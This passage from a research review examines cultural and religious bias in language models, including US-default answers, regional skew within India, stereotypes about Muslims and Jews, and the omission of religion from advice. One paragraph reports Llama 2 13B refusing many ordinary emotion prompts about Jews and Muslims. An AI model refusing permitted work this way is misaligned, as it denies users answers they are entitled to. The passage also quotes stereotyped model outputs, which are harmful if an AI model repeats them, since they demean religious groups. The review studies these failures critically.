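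The subtraction is necessary because countries sometimes share an answer. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the US, so "21" is correct when the question is asked in Indonesian. Suppose a model answers ten questions in Japanese, and the US answer is also right for Japan on two of them. If five responses contain the US answer, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Across all models, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, and the average score was 0.24. Falcon 3 scored about 0, and Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.42.

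Some of these responses serve the user much worse than others. In 6.5% of all responses, the US answer replaced the local one, as when a model was asked in French about "the constitution" and gave the date of the American one. Another 8.7% gave an answer that is valid in the US and in some countries that speak the language, but not in others. For example, 911 as the emergency number in Spanish is correct for Mexico but not for Spain, which uses 112. The largest group, 17.5%, gave the correct local answer and added the American one. When asked in Korean for the international phone code, a model answered that it depends on the location and listed the codes for South Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan, which gives a user in Seoul the right code and two unnecessary ones.

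The score treats all of these alike, and it also penalises long lists. LocQA reasonably counts the US as one of 20 Spanish-speaking countries. If a model answered questions in Spanish by correctly listing the answer for each of the 20, every response would include the US answer, and the model would look heavily biased.

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning and found higher US scores after tuning in every family. The tuned versions also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). The researchers suggest that tuning teaches models to be helpful by offering several options, and that the US is the option they habitually add. The evidence supports this, but it means that a higher score often reflects a longer answer that still includes the local information. Conversely, models that gave fewer concrete answers tended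 to have lower US scores. The software could not match any answer in 18% of responses, some of which may have been sensible questions about which country the user meant.

Naming the country helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the questions with a line such as "Locale: Mexico". Among the more accurate models, a larger share of the remaining errors were US answers. That share can be larger even if the more accurate models don't give more US answers. For example, if one model makes 30 mistakes and another makes 10, and each gives three US answers, the shares are 10% and 30%.

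### Larger countries within a language

LocQA's other score compares countries that share a language. For a country c,

B_R(c) = c's share of the answers the model gives / c's share of the answers in the data

A value of 1 means the model's answers fit the country as often as they would if it treated all countries equally. For example, if Brazil and Portugal have different answers to ten questions, and the model gives Brazil's answer to eight and Portugal's to two, Brazil scores 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and Portugal scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each is 0.6 away from 1, so the average skew for Portuguese is 0.6.

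In Spanish, the models' answers fitted the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina too often, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. In French, they fitted France too often, and Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali too rarely. In English, they fitted the US too often, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia too rarely.

The number of speakers in a country accounts for 41% of the variation between countries. On average, a country with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher. Spain and Mexico are both over-represented, although Spain has little more than a third of Mexico's population. Spain may have more text on the web per person, but the study didn't test this.

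The two scores look quite different when the questions are split by subject.

| Subject | Pull towards the US | Skew between countries |
|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Language | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Holidays and calendar | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Leisure and culture | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Law | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Models show little bias towards the US on questions about leisure and culture, but they favour particular countries far more strongly than on any other topic. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that on cultural topics, models favour the most populous countries where the language is spoken.

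This category contains only three questions, which is little evidence for that conclusion. They cover whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup, what the retirement age is, and how many children the average family has. The football question could produce much of the skew by itself. A model that answers "yes" in Spanish is right about the men's teams of Argentina, Spain and Uruguay, and wrong about the other 17 countries on the list. In Portuguese, German and French, "yes" fits Brazil, Germany and France, which are also the largest or richest countries in their groups. None of the questions is about food, clothing or rituals, so the results don't show whether models describe Mexican food when someone asks in Spanish about "the national dish".

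### Customs in five regions of India

Even a country's name can be too vague. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put the same 611 questions about everyday life to 25 people, five from each of five regions of India (North, South, East, West and Central). Each person had spent most of their life in their region. The questions covered eight subjects, including food, clothing, festivals, money and traffic.

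A region got an official answer to a question only if at least four of its five respondents gave the same one. This left 515 questions with an answer from at least one region, and 1,630 regional answers in all. For example, people in the North, West and Central regions said that shops offer most discounts around Diwali, while people in the South named Diwali and Pongal, and people in the East named Durga Puja.

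All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and they all agreed on 52 of them (39.4%). Any two regions agreed more often, from 60% for South and East to 68% for North and Central. Agreement also varied by subject, with all five regions giving the same answer to 22.6% of the questions on traffic, 6.0% of those on food and 1.8% (two of 109) of those on festivals and rituals. These percentages are lower than 39.4% partly because they include questions that at least one region had no answer to.

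Madhusudan and colleagues defined agreement strictly, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. With five people per region, some of the differences may also be between individuals. Measuring how often two groups from the same region agree would require a second group from each region. Still, some differences are too large to be a matter of wording. Asked about games at harvest festivals, southerners named jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a bull, and people in Central India named flying kites.

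The participants came from an online recruitment site, so they probably included few villagers or people who don't speak English. Including more of them would surely have revealed greater variation.

### Half marks for saying too much

Madhusudan and colleagues then asked eight models the questions with the region named, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Each model answered every question 30 times. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each answer one point if correct, half a point if partly correct, and none if wrong.

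| Model | Overall score (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Partly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 51.6 | 20.9 | 17.8 | 61.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 52.6 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.4 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.3 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 64.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49.5 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 75.3 |
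| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 75.3 |

The overall scores are close together, from 49.5% to 52.6%, because most answers were partly correct, and a model whose every answer was partly correct would score exactly 50%. Similar scores therefore don't show that the models know equally much. The models differ more in the other columns. Claude had the fewest wrong answers and the second fewest correct ones.

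The researchers examined 100 of Claude's partly correct answers to find out what was wrong with them. Of these, 89 explained too much, one explained too little, and ten did both. For example, when asked which colours people in West India avoid, the participants had said that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. The models added the day of the new moon, periods of mourning and particular weekdays.

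Madhusudan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models elaborate on a generic idea of India because they lack knowledge of the region. They may be right, but nobody checked whether the additions were false. The official answers come from people who had reason to be brief because the survey had 611 questions. Some of them may well follow rules they didn't mention, such as avoiding black on certain weekdays. The additions are a problem for the reader either way, because someone who wants to know what to wear to a wedding in Gujarat gets four rules and no indication of which one people actually follow.

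### Which India a model picks

In another test, the models chose between the regions' answers without knowing which region each came from. The researchers used 79 questions to which at least three regions had given different answers. When a model chose an answer that several regions shared, those regions split the credit. If the models had no preference, each region would get about 20% of the credit.

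| Region | Share of choices, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8 |
| North | 22.4–26.1 |
| South | 16.6–19.9 |
| East | 13.3–18.9 |
| West | 12.9–17.7 |

All eight models chose Central and North too often. The paper reports that this is far beyond chance, but its test seems to count each of the 30 runs as a separate observation, even though the runs repeat the same questions. With 79 questions, chance in which ones were selected could easily shift a region's share by four points. The result for Central is therefore more convincing than the one for North.

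Models may also tend to choose the answer that most regions share. This would favour Central and North, which agree most with each other, even if the models had no bias towards those regions' customs. It can't be the whole explanation, because West also often agrees with both and the models chose it least.

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the dominance of Hindi, the main language of northern and central India. Hindi has 10 to 100 times as much text on the web as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. They also mention Bollywood, the Hindi film industry, whose studios are in Mumbai, in western India. They tested none of these explanations.

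### Three Indian traditions retold

Regional differences can also shrink when a model tells a story. For *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short pieces in three Indian traditions. In the first, priests in Rajasthan sing the epic of Pabuji, a hero who protects cattle, in front of a painted scroll. The second is Sangam poetry, written in Tamil about two thousand years ago, which separates poems of love from poems of war and public life. The third is Bengali folk tales, which are set in villages and often have morally ambiguous heroines.

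Software converted every piece, and 42 passages from English versions of the originals, into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. The models' pieces were closer to their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so the models did distinguish between the traditions. But the average pieces from different traditions were also quite similar to each other (0.52 to 0.66). Rathore calls this partial homogenisation.

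The paper gives no such figure for the originals, so the loss is hard to estimate. Averages tend to resemble each other more than individual texts do, because averaging removes what is peculiar to each text. The measure also can't identify what is missing. A Bengali tale with an obedient heroine and one with a scheming heroine might score much the same if both had a village, a king and a fish. Rathore suspects the high scores for Rajasthan came partly from names such as "Pabuji" and "Marwar", which appeared in the prompts as well as the originals.

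Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced pieces much less similar to the originals than English prompts did. Similarity scores fell by 0.26 for Rajasthan, 0.11 for Tamil and 0.27 for Bengali. This is weak evidence that the local language makes a model less faithful, because the originals were in English translation and the scoring software was trained mainly on English. A faithful story in Bengali would probably have scored lower too.

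Rathore also describes TALES, a much larger study by Bhagat and colleagues that used human annotators. The 108 annotators, from 71 regions of India, found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of 540 stories. Yet models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions on the same material in English. When asked directly, the models can therefore produce much of the information missing from the stories.

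### When a default is reasonable

"Default" means something different in each of these tests. CAMeL's Arab sentences already establish the culture, so the model needs no default, and a Western dish is a mistake. In LocQA, the language narrows the choice of country, but the model can still list several countries or request clarification. The Indian multiple-choice test forces the model to pick one region, even if it would otherwise name all five. Li and colleagues measured how much the model's answers overlapped when the neighbour's nationality was included and when it was left out.

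If a model must give one answer without knowing the user's country or region, it will mislead the fewest people by choosing the answer that is right for most of those likely to ask. It should therefore assume Mexico more often than Honduras when a question is in Spanish, because Honduras has less than a tenth as many people. LocQA counts that as bias because it weights every country equally. The Indian test similarly uses a baseline of 20% for each region, whatever its population. Both baselines are useful for finding out who gets left out, but a model that matched them would be wrong for more users. The number of likely users can't, however, justify giving the date of the American constitution to someone who asks in French.

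*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* reports that models with no information about the user mostly declined to guess a country, and that when they did guess, they most often chose the US. Yet they gave measurements in metric units, which most of the world uses but Americans rarely do. After two hints, such as a French shop and a French phone number, the models identified the country almost perfectly but often still chose the wrong units. Telling them to work out the user's country before answering largely closed this gap between identifying the country and using its units in the bigger models.

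The language of a prompt is weaker evidence of the user's country than it seems. Naous and colleagues point out that Arabic speakers outside the Arab world may want answers that fit where they live. For example, a Moroccan in Montreal who asks in Arabic for the emergency number needs the Canadian one. English is the least informative language. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) finds that models mostly write American English when the prompt doesn't specify a variety, and that asking for British English reduces the American usage but doesn't always eliminate it.

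*The Culture Within* (2026) reports that models treat the social norms of English-speaking countries as standard, so users elsewhere have to supply context that an American or Australian can leave out. Naming the country didn't always solve the problem. Even when three models had correctly identified a country's norm in a restricted format, their free-form answers followed it only 65% to 81% of the time.

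The harm from a wrong guess also depends on the question. A wrong emergency number can do harm, unlike a wrong guess about harvest games. The model can remove most of the risk by stating what it has assumed, as in "In Mexico, it's 911", so that a reader in Spain knows to ask again. When customs vary within a country, the model can name the region too. An answer about sales in India could say that shops discount most around Diwali, and around Durga Puja in the East, which is more accurate than naming Diwali alone and much shorter than listing every festival.

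## Religions: stereotyped when named, left out when not

Models tend to assume a default country or region when a prompt names none. With religion, they more often leave the subject out, at least when people ask for advice on everyday problems. When a prompt does name a religion, or hints at one through a person's name, models have often answered with stereotypes.

### "Two Muslims walked into a"

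In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained any of 26 words or phrases, such as "bomb", "shooting" and "kill". By this count, 66 of the 100 were violent, compared with about 15 when the prompt said "Christians".

The list is crude enough to produce false matches. It matches parts of words, so "ax" would also match "relax", and it could count as violent a continuation in the paper where two Muslims order "two shots of vodka". But the same list applied to every religion, so false matches are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A keyword also doesn't show who commits the violence. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports a hand check of violent continuations from a later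 version of the model. In 27% of them, the people named in the prompt were not the perpetrators.

In another test, GPT-3 completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. With "Jewish" in place of "Muslim", the completion was "money" 5% of the time.

Abid and colleagues also put a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent continuations fell from 66% to 46%, and the six most effective adjectives lowered it to 20%. "Calm" made little difference, but "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it shifted the story to money and restaurants.

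The direct association had almost disappeared by the 2022 replication, which used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to reduce such output. About 3% of the continuations about Muslims featured a violent criminal, and none of those about Christians or Hindus did. However, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that common Muslim names raised the rate of violent continuations several-fold. The later ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with or without names.

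This seems to conflict with the finding by Lutz and colleagues that names lead to fewer stereotypes than labels do. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had reduced the earlier model's stereotyping in response to the word "Muslim" but not in response to names that suggest a person is Muslim. The two studies also used different models and measured different things.

According to *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), studies as recent as 2025 still found that models link Islam with violence, but there is little research on religious bias.

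### One emotion for each religion

In *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues asked seven models to answer as people of different religious backgrounds. Each prompt described one of 7,586 events that people had reported in an international survey, such as the death of a grandmother. The model had to name the main emotion it would feel as, for example, a devout Hindu or a "cultural" Catholic, who identifies with the heritage but doesn't practise. The personas covered six religious groups, with three levels of practice each, plus a non-religious person. With three wordings of the instruction, the models gave about three million answers in total.

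The paper's counts for Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, show how often one word dominated. The percentages are out of the 22,758 prompts for each devout believer.

| Devout believer | Most frequent answer | Share of prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | compassion | 49 |
| Jew | shame | 42 |
| Hindu | dharma | 41 |
| Catholic | sorrow | 31 |
| Protestant | fear | 16 |
| Muslim | fear | 13 |

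Dharma is a set of principles for living well, not an emotion. The model's second most frequent answer for Hindus was ahimsa, the principle of non-violence. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models portray the main religions of the United States and Europe with more nuance than Eastern ones. The table supports this for Protestants, but the answers for Muslims were at least as varied.

Religions teach their followers which emotions to cultivate, so a stereotype is hard to distinguish from an educated guess here. Buddhism values compassion highly, but it gives equal weight to love, joy and equanimity, which most of the models seldom mentioned. Llama 3 models often answered "krodha" for Hindus, a Sanskrit word for wrath, which Hindu teaching discourages and which is close to the opposite of ahimsa (nonviolence). A model that relied on doctrine would be unlikely to switch between krodha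 and ahimsa from one version to the next. The study doesn't compare the models' answers with those of real Buddhists or Hindus, so it can't show how far the answers are from what believers feel.

Llama 2 13B refused to answer 55.6% of the prompts about Jews and 31.8% of those about Muslims, but less than 10% of those about Christians and Hindus. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that Judaism and Islam appeared in the model's training data mostly in discussions of hate speech. The refusals may have prevented some offensive answers, but they also meant that a question about a Jewish person's grief often got no answer. The larger Llama 3 model refused fewer than one prompt in a thousand, and GPT-4o refused none. GPT-4o also attributed similar emotions to every group except Buddhists.

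### Characters with Jewish names

A stereotype can be mostly complimentary. In *From Myth to Model* (2026), the Israeli psychologists Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead had GPT-4 Turbo invent 252 Americans, half of them with Jewish names, and write a biography of about 100 words for each. They removed the names and all references to religion, then had language models rate the characters. The models rated those originally given Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and as less likable.

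The results held for DeepSeek-V3 and a Mistral model. The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* reports that 378 people also rated the biographies and saw the same pattern, so the pattern isn't just a quirk of the models that did the rating.

Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) quotes two of the biographies. Zachary Oppenheimer is a sharp-minded financial analyst who struggles with the downsides of success. Curtis Stewart, the same age, "brings history to life" and is stubborn but supportive. Most readers would probably find an ambitious analyst more competent and less warm than a history enthusiast, regardless of their religions, so much of the stereotype may come from the jobs the model assigned.

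The prompt encouraged this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, the model had to imagine itself as a novelist who is good at matching names to character traits. Such a novelist uses what readers associate with a name. The experiment shows that the models had learned the association, but it's weaker evidence that they apply it when someone named Katz asks for help with a job application.

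The study's last step is less convincing. The researchers asked the models for fictional characters matching descriptions based on the trait profiles. For the Jewish profile, the models named antiheroes such as Walter White and Michael Corleone. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) lists Charlie Brown and Bilbo Baggins among the matches for the other profile. The researchers then said they were studying prejudice and asked the models which social groups people associate with the antiheroes' traits. All three models named Jews. A historian of antisemitism might well give the same answer, so it shows knowledge of the stereotype but not necessarily a tendency to use it.

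GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is newer than the models it tested.

### Advice on changing religion

A more recent study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers told each model that the user had belonged to one religious or non-religious group for life and now felt drawn to another, using all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), and its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

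For each group, the researchers subtracted the average score of replies about leaving from the average score of replies about joining. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest results, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest.

Atheism and the Jehovah's Witnesses both had low results, but for different reasons. The models generally encouraged people to become atheists, but they encouraged atheists who were drawn to a religion even more. They mostly discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user that the organisation had "serious documented problems" and that former members report great psychological harm from leaving. Buddhism's result was balanced on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it, while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 disfavoured it.

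Israelsen and colleagues don't treat every asymmetry as bias, because religions differ in how easy they are to join and leave. For example, a warning about a group that shuns former members may be good advice. It's harder to think of a similar reason for models to disagree so much about Buddhism.

### Everyday questions without religion

All of these prompts name or imply a religion. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied questions that do neither, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. They define "omissive bias" as a model systematically leaving out a relevant perspective. They test for it with the AllFaith benchmark, which comes from a group of American universities, most of them religious.

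| Group of themes | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner life | 53 | How can I get over my depression? |
| Relationships | 41 | How to practice forgiveness? |
| Worldview and ethics | 56 | What happens after we die? |

The researchers asked each of 27 models these 150 questions once, with no system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 27, judged whether each answer referred to religious ideas, practices or leaders. A passing mention, such as a suggestion to pray or talk to a rabbi, earned full credit even if it was inaccurate or unhelpful.

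The average score was 0.084, so a typical model mentioned religion in about 13 of its 150 answers. Most models scored close to 0.1. Grok 4.20 scored well above the rest, and Wingate and colleagues wonder whether this is because Grok was trained on posts from X, where people often bring up religion.

In a survey of 1,125 Americans, each person read ten questions and rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The averages were around 3 ("maybe") for every theme. More religious people gave higher ratings, but non-religious people also gave moderate ones. Across questions, the correlation between people's ratings and the models' mentions of religion was only 0.257, so models weren't much more likely to bring it up where people expected it more.

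The paper contradicts itself on which themes lead models to mention religion most. According to its summary and discussion, models mention religion more readily when the subject is death, meaning or truth than when it is grief, marriage or addiction. But its results section reports lower scores for meaning and purpose and higher scores for grief.

The choice of questions may explain this. The paper's discussion section uses category names that seem to belong to an earlier pool of 343 questions, from which the researchers kept the 150 with the biggest mismatch between models and people. If models often mentioned religion when asked about death, many of those questions would have matched people's expectations and dropped out. The answers to the remaining death questions would then look unusually secular. The contrast between death and grief could be real for the larger pool, but the paper doesn't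 show whether it is.

### How much the AllFaith score can show

The researchers kept the 150 questions on which models did worst, which also affects the headline score of 0.084. If models mentioned religion in half of their answers to the 193 discarded questions, the average for the whole pool would be (150 × 0.084 + 193 × 0.5) / 343 = 0.32, nearly four times the published score. The real figure for the discarded questions may be much lower than half.

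The choice of questions had already favoured religion. Of the 150 questions, 109 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 conversations. One language model cut these to about 4,500, GPT-5 cut them to about 1,100, and people chose the final ones. GPT-5 was instructed to keep a question only if a good answer "would likely be incomplete" without religion or spirituality, so the assumption that religion belongs in the answers is built into the benchmark.

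In this step, GPT-5, one of the 27 models tested, picked out questions where religion was relevant when the instructions asked it to check. Yet models rarely mentioned religion when they answered such questions. Similarly, GPT-3 recognised Vietnam from iced coffee but left the coffee out of its own descriptions. The comparison is loose because the instructions gave GPT-5 detailed criteria.

The other 41 questions come from religious and academic partners, including 26 from Latter-day Saint materials. Only five are from Jewish sources and three from a Catholic university, although Catholics were the largest group in the survey, at 21.9%.

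The survey may also have raised expectations. Participants were told that they were about to read "ethical, moral or religious questions" and then saw God, prayer and pastors listed as things an answer might mention. The questions were also about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone may expect a neighbour to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so. The participants were all Americans, with an average age of 50. Expectations would probably be higher in Nigeria and lower in the Czech Republic, so even a model that matched this survey perfectly would be wrong for many users.

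The judge seems to have scored answers more strictly than the rule required. The paper's example of an answer with no religious content is GPT-5.4's reply to someone who regrets many mistakes. The reply ends by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader, and mentioning one should have earned full credit.

### Is silence about religion a mistake?

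For some of the questions, leaving religion out is easy to defend. When asked how old the universe is, the models answered about 13.8 billion years, and the paper's objection is that they didn't mention creation stories. Most people who ask this question presumably want the number.

The question about regrets is a better case for the benchmark. Religions have long-established practices for people who have done wrong, such as confession and repentance, and a believer might find them more useful than a list of personal rules for next year. Wingate and colleagues also argue that leaving religion out isn't neutral, because an answer that recommends a therapist but never a priest favours one kind of help.

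However, a model that mentions religion without knowing the user's beliefs has to choose which one. Advice to "talk to your pastor" assumes the user is Christian. An atheist who has just lost a child may find any mention of God hurtful, and a devout Catholic probably already knows they can talk to a priest. A developer could therefore reasonably have the model wait until the user brings up religion. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge the risk of seeming to proselytise, and suggest that models offer religious support as one option or ask whether the user would like it.

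The developers probably didn't decide to have their models leave religion out. Wingate and colleagues found almost nothing about religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave. They think the models leave it out as a side effect of training that favours therapeutic and procedural advice.

The benchmark can't distinguish a thoughtful policy from a side effect. It also doesn't penalize mentioning religion where it doesn't belong, so a model could get a perfect score by ending every answer with a suggestion to speak to a religious leader.

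### Births, weddings and funerals in India

Leaving religion out is harder to defend when a story is about a ritual, because the writer has to choose a tradition. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked it to mention caste. The researchers used the other half to study religion, which they identified in each story from details such as a mosque, a Vedic chant or the name of a god.

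Given a plain prompt, the model overrepresented Hindus relative to their share of the population for every ritual in every state. Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, were almost absent. Showing the model its earlier stories and asking for "another" or "a different" one made little difference, except in the eastern state of Odisha, where more of the stories were about tribal communities.

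Seth and colleagues call this a winner-take-all pattern, in which a majority in the training text takes up nearly all of the output. They don't know how common Muslim weddings are in that text, so they can't measure how far the model exaggerated the majority. The English word "ritual" may also have steered the model towards Hinduism. A user who asks for "a Muslim wedding" will presumably get one, so the problem affects people who ask only for a wedding in Uttar Pradesh and never learn that a large minority there marries differently.

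The stories for Odisha were more varied but gave little information. They used phrases such as "a tribal ritual" without naming the tribe, much as GPT-4 called an Algerian neighbour's clothes "traditional". They often portrayed death as a celebration close to nature, with music and dancing. Invented ritual names were also most common for Odisha, appearing in 96 stories, compared with 26 for Uttar Pradesh. Some of these names may be real, since Seth and colleagues admit that minority customs are often poorly documented.

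### Tests of rules and texts

Other researchers have tested what models know about religions, but mostly about Islamic texts and law. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) has 10,013 multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and law. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests nine models on Sunni and Shia law, using 38 foundational texts written over more than 1,200 years. *JaleesBench* (2026), a later benchmark for AI assistants, reports that the best model on *IslamicLegalBench* was correct 68% of the time and made up content in 21% of its answers.

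*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) comes closest to testing models on branches within a religion. Its questions cover rulings from each of the four main Sunni schools of law, in Arabic and English. Accuracy varied between the schools, and every model did worse in Arabic, the language of the original sources. GPT-4o was the most accurate, while Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, were better at declining questions they couldn't answer correctly.

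Islamic law covers food, dress and prayer, so these tests are partly relevant to customs. But a model could correctly state every rule about slaughtering an animal and still be unable to describe what a family in Senegal cooks for a feast.

*Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) tests models on the "little traditions" of Indian minorities, local customs passed on mainly through songs, stories and practice. Each case describes a local custom, and the model chooses between it and the dominant one. The test therefore measures whether a model takes that description into account, not whether it could have described the custom unaided.

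Madhusudan and colleagues asked people in India about food restrictions on holy days, religious taboos and the music for particular rituals. But they sorted the answers by region, not religion, so their scores can't show whether a model knows more about Hindu festivals than about Christian or Sikh ones.

Researchers have therefore hardly tested descriptions of everyday religious practice. Nobody seems to have published a study in which current models describe the food, dress, rituals and festivals of particular faiths and members of those faiths rate the results. Nguyen and colleagues had raters score CANDLE's statements about religions, but not GPT-3's, and they didn't choose the raters for their faith. MANGO has too few statements on religions to test much. The gap is widest for small and indigenous religions. Israelsen and colleagues included Bahá'ís and Latter-day Saints but left tribal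 and folk traditions, and finer divisions within the large religions, for future work.

### Why a religion is harder to describe than a country

Statements about religions are hard to rate partly because a religion's official teachings can differ from its followers' habits. "Catholics don't eat meat on Fridays in Lent" is correct as a rule, but many Catholics ignore it. Raters may therefore disagree about whether the statement is plausible, depending on whether they think of the rule or of the Catholics they know. A statement about what Germans drink doesn't have this problem because there is no official rule to compare it with.

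Branches of a religion can also differ in their rules and beliefs. The Hanafi school of Sunni law forbids most shellfish, while the other three main schools allow it. In Hindu philosophy, one school teaches that the self and ultimate reality are the same, and another that they are separate. A sentence beginning "Muslims eat" or "Hindus believe" therefore either describes only some followers or is vague enough to fit all of them.

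Religious practice depends on place as much as on doctrine. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues mention the Toraja of Indonesia, who keep the embalmed bodies of relatives at home for months or years before burial. Most Toraja are now Christians, but this custom would puzzle Christians almost anywhere else, so a single description of Christian funerals would not fit both groups.

Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh, where about 13 million people are Hindu. Some found AI useful. One woman who knew little about the scriptures asked for verses that fitted everyday problems such as stress at work. But participants also complained that models reduced a varied religion to one version and misrepresented their culture. The researchers point out that accounts of Hinduism are usually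 based on India, while Hindus in Bangladesh have their own devotional traditions and live as a minority. Fifteen interviews can't show how often models misrepresent Hinduism, but they do show that a description acceptable to Hindus in India may not satisfy those in Bangladesh.

This makes it hard to choose raters. For *Mod-Guide* (2026), a study of content moderation in Bangladesh, a Hindu expert with a certificate in scripture reviewed GPT-4's responses to ten posts. He found most of the information "somewhat correct" but objected to presenting any single viewpoint as the Hindu one. He came from an underprivileged caste, and a temple priest from a high caste might have marked different sentences as wrong. Five believers from one branch may reject a custom that another branch considers essential, so they are a less reliable guide to their religion than five lifelong residents are to what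 people eat in their city.

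## Giving models cultural knowledge at the time of writing

When a model gives generic or biased answers about a culture, a developer can look up relevant statements and add them to the prompt without changing the model. This is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Other fixes include having several copies of a model discuss an answer and training the model further on cultural text.

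### From a restaurant bill to a statement about tipping

Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval with MANGO, the collection they drew from GPT-3.5. In one test case, an American called John is visiting his friend Kenji in Tokyo. Their dinner costs 8,000 yen, and John says he'll leave 10,000. The model has to write Kenji's reply.

1. Software replaces the two names in the description of the situation with X and Y, so that they don't distract the search.
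2. A small model turns the description into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every statement in MANGO.
3. Software measures how similar the description is to each statement.
4. It fetches the two closest statements, as long as their similarity is above 0.5.
5. It adds them to the prompt, next to the situation and the conversation so far.

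The similarity of two lists a and b is

similarity = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

With only two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

For the restaurant example, the search returned a statement that tipping is uncommon in Japan and can seem rude. GPT-3.5 had Kenji thank John for his generosity when the prompt lacked this statement, but tell him that 8,000 yen was enough when the prompt included it. GPT-3.5 had originally written the statement itself, so it already had the fact but used it only when the prompt contained it.

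Other searches were less useful. In one situation, a Spanish woman is about to have dinner with a Bedouin family in Jordan. The two closest statements were that Bedouins are known for their nomadic life, hospitality and desert skills, and that desert cultures show hospitality by offering guests food, drinks and shelter. The first is close to a stereotype, and the second hardly sets desert cultures apart, since hosts offer guests food and drinks almost everywhere. For an Argentine who pats a Korean friend on the back, one of the two closest statements was about how to beckon politely. All four statements had a similarity of about 0.52, just over the threshold.

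### Which replies raters preferred

Raters compared single replies like Kenji's, written with and without MANGO statements, in 100 situations per model. For GPT-3.5, a Mistral model and Google's Bard, they significantly preferred the replies written with the statements and found them more specific and more culturally sensitive.

Nguyen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write whole dialogues for 100 situations. The table gives the percentage of ratings that favoured each version.

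| Criterion | Without statements | With statements | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 39.3 | 38.7 | 22.0 |
| Consistency | 21.0 | 22.7 | 56.3 |
| Specificity | 36.7 | 43.0 | 20.3 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 22.7 | 28.3 | 49.0 |
| Overall quality | 40.7 | 44.7 | 14.6 |

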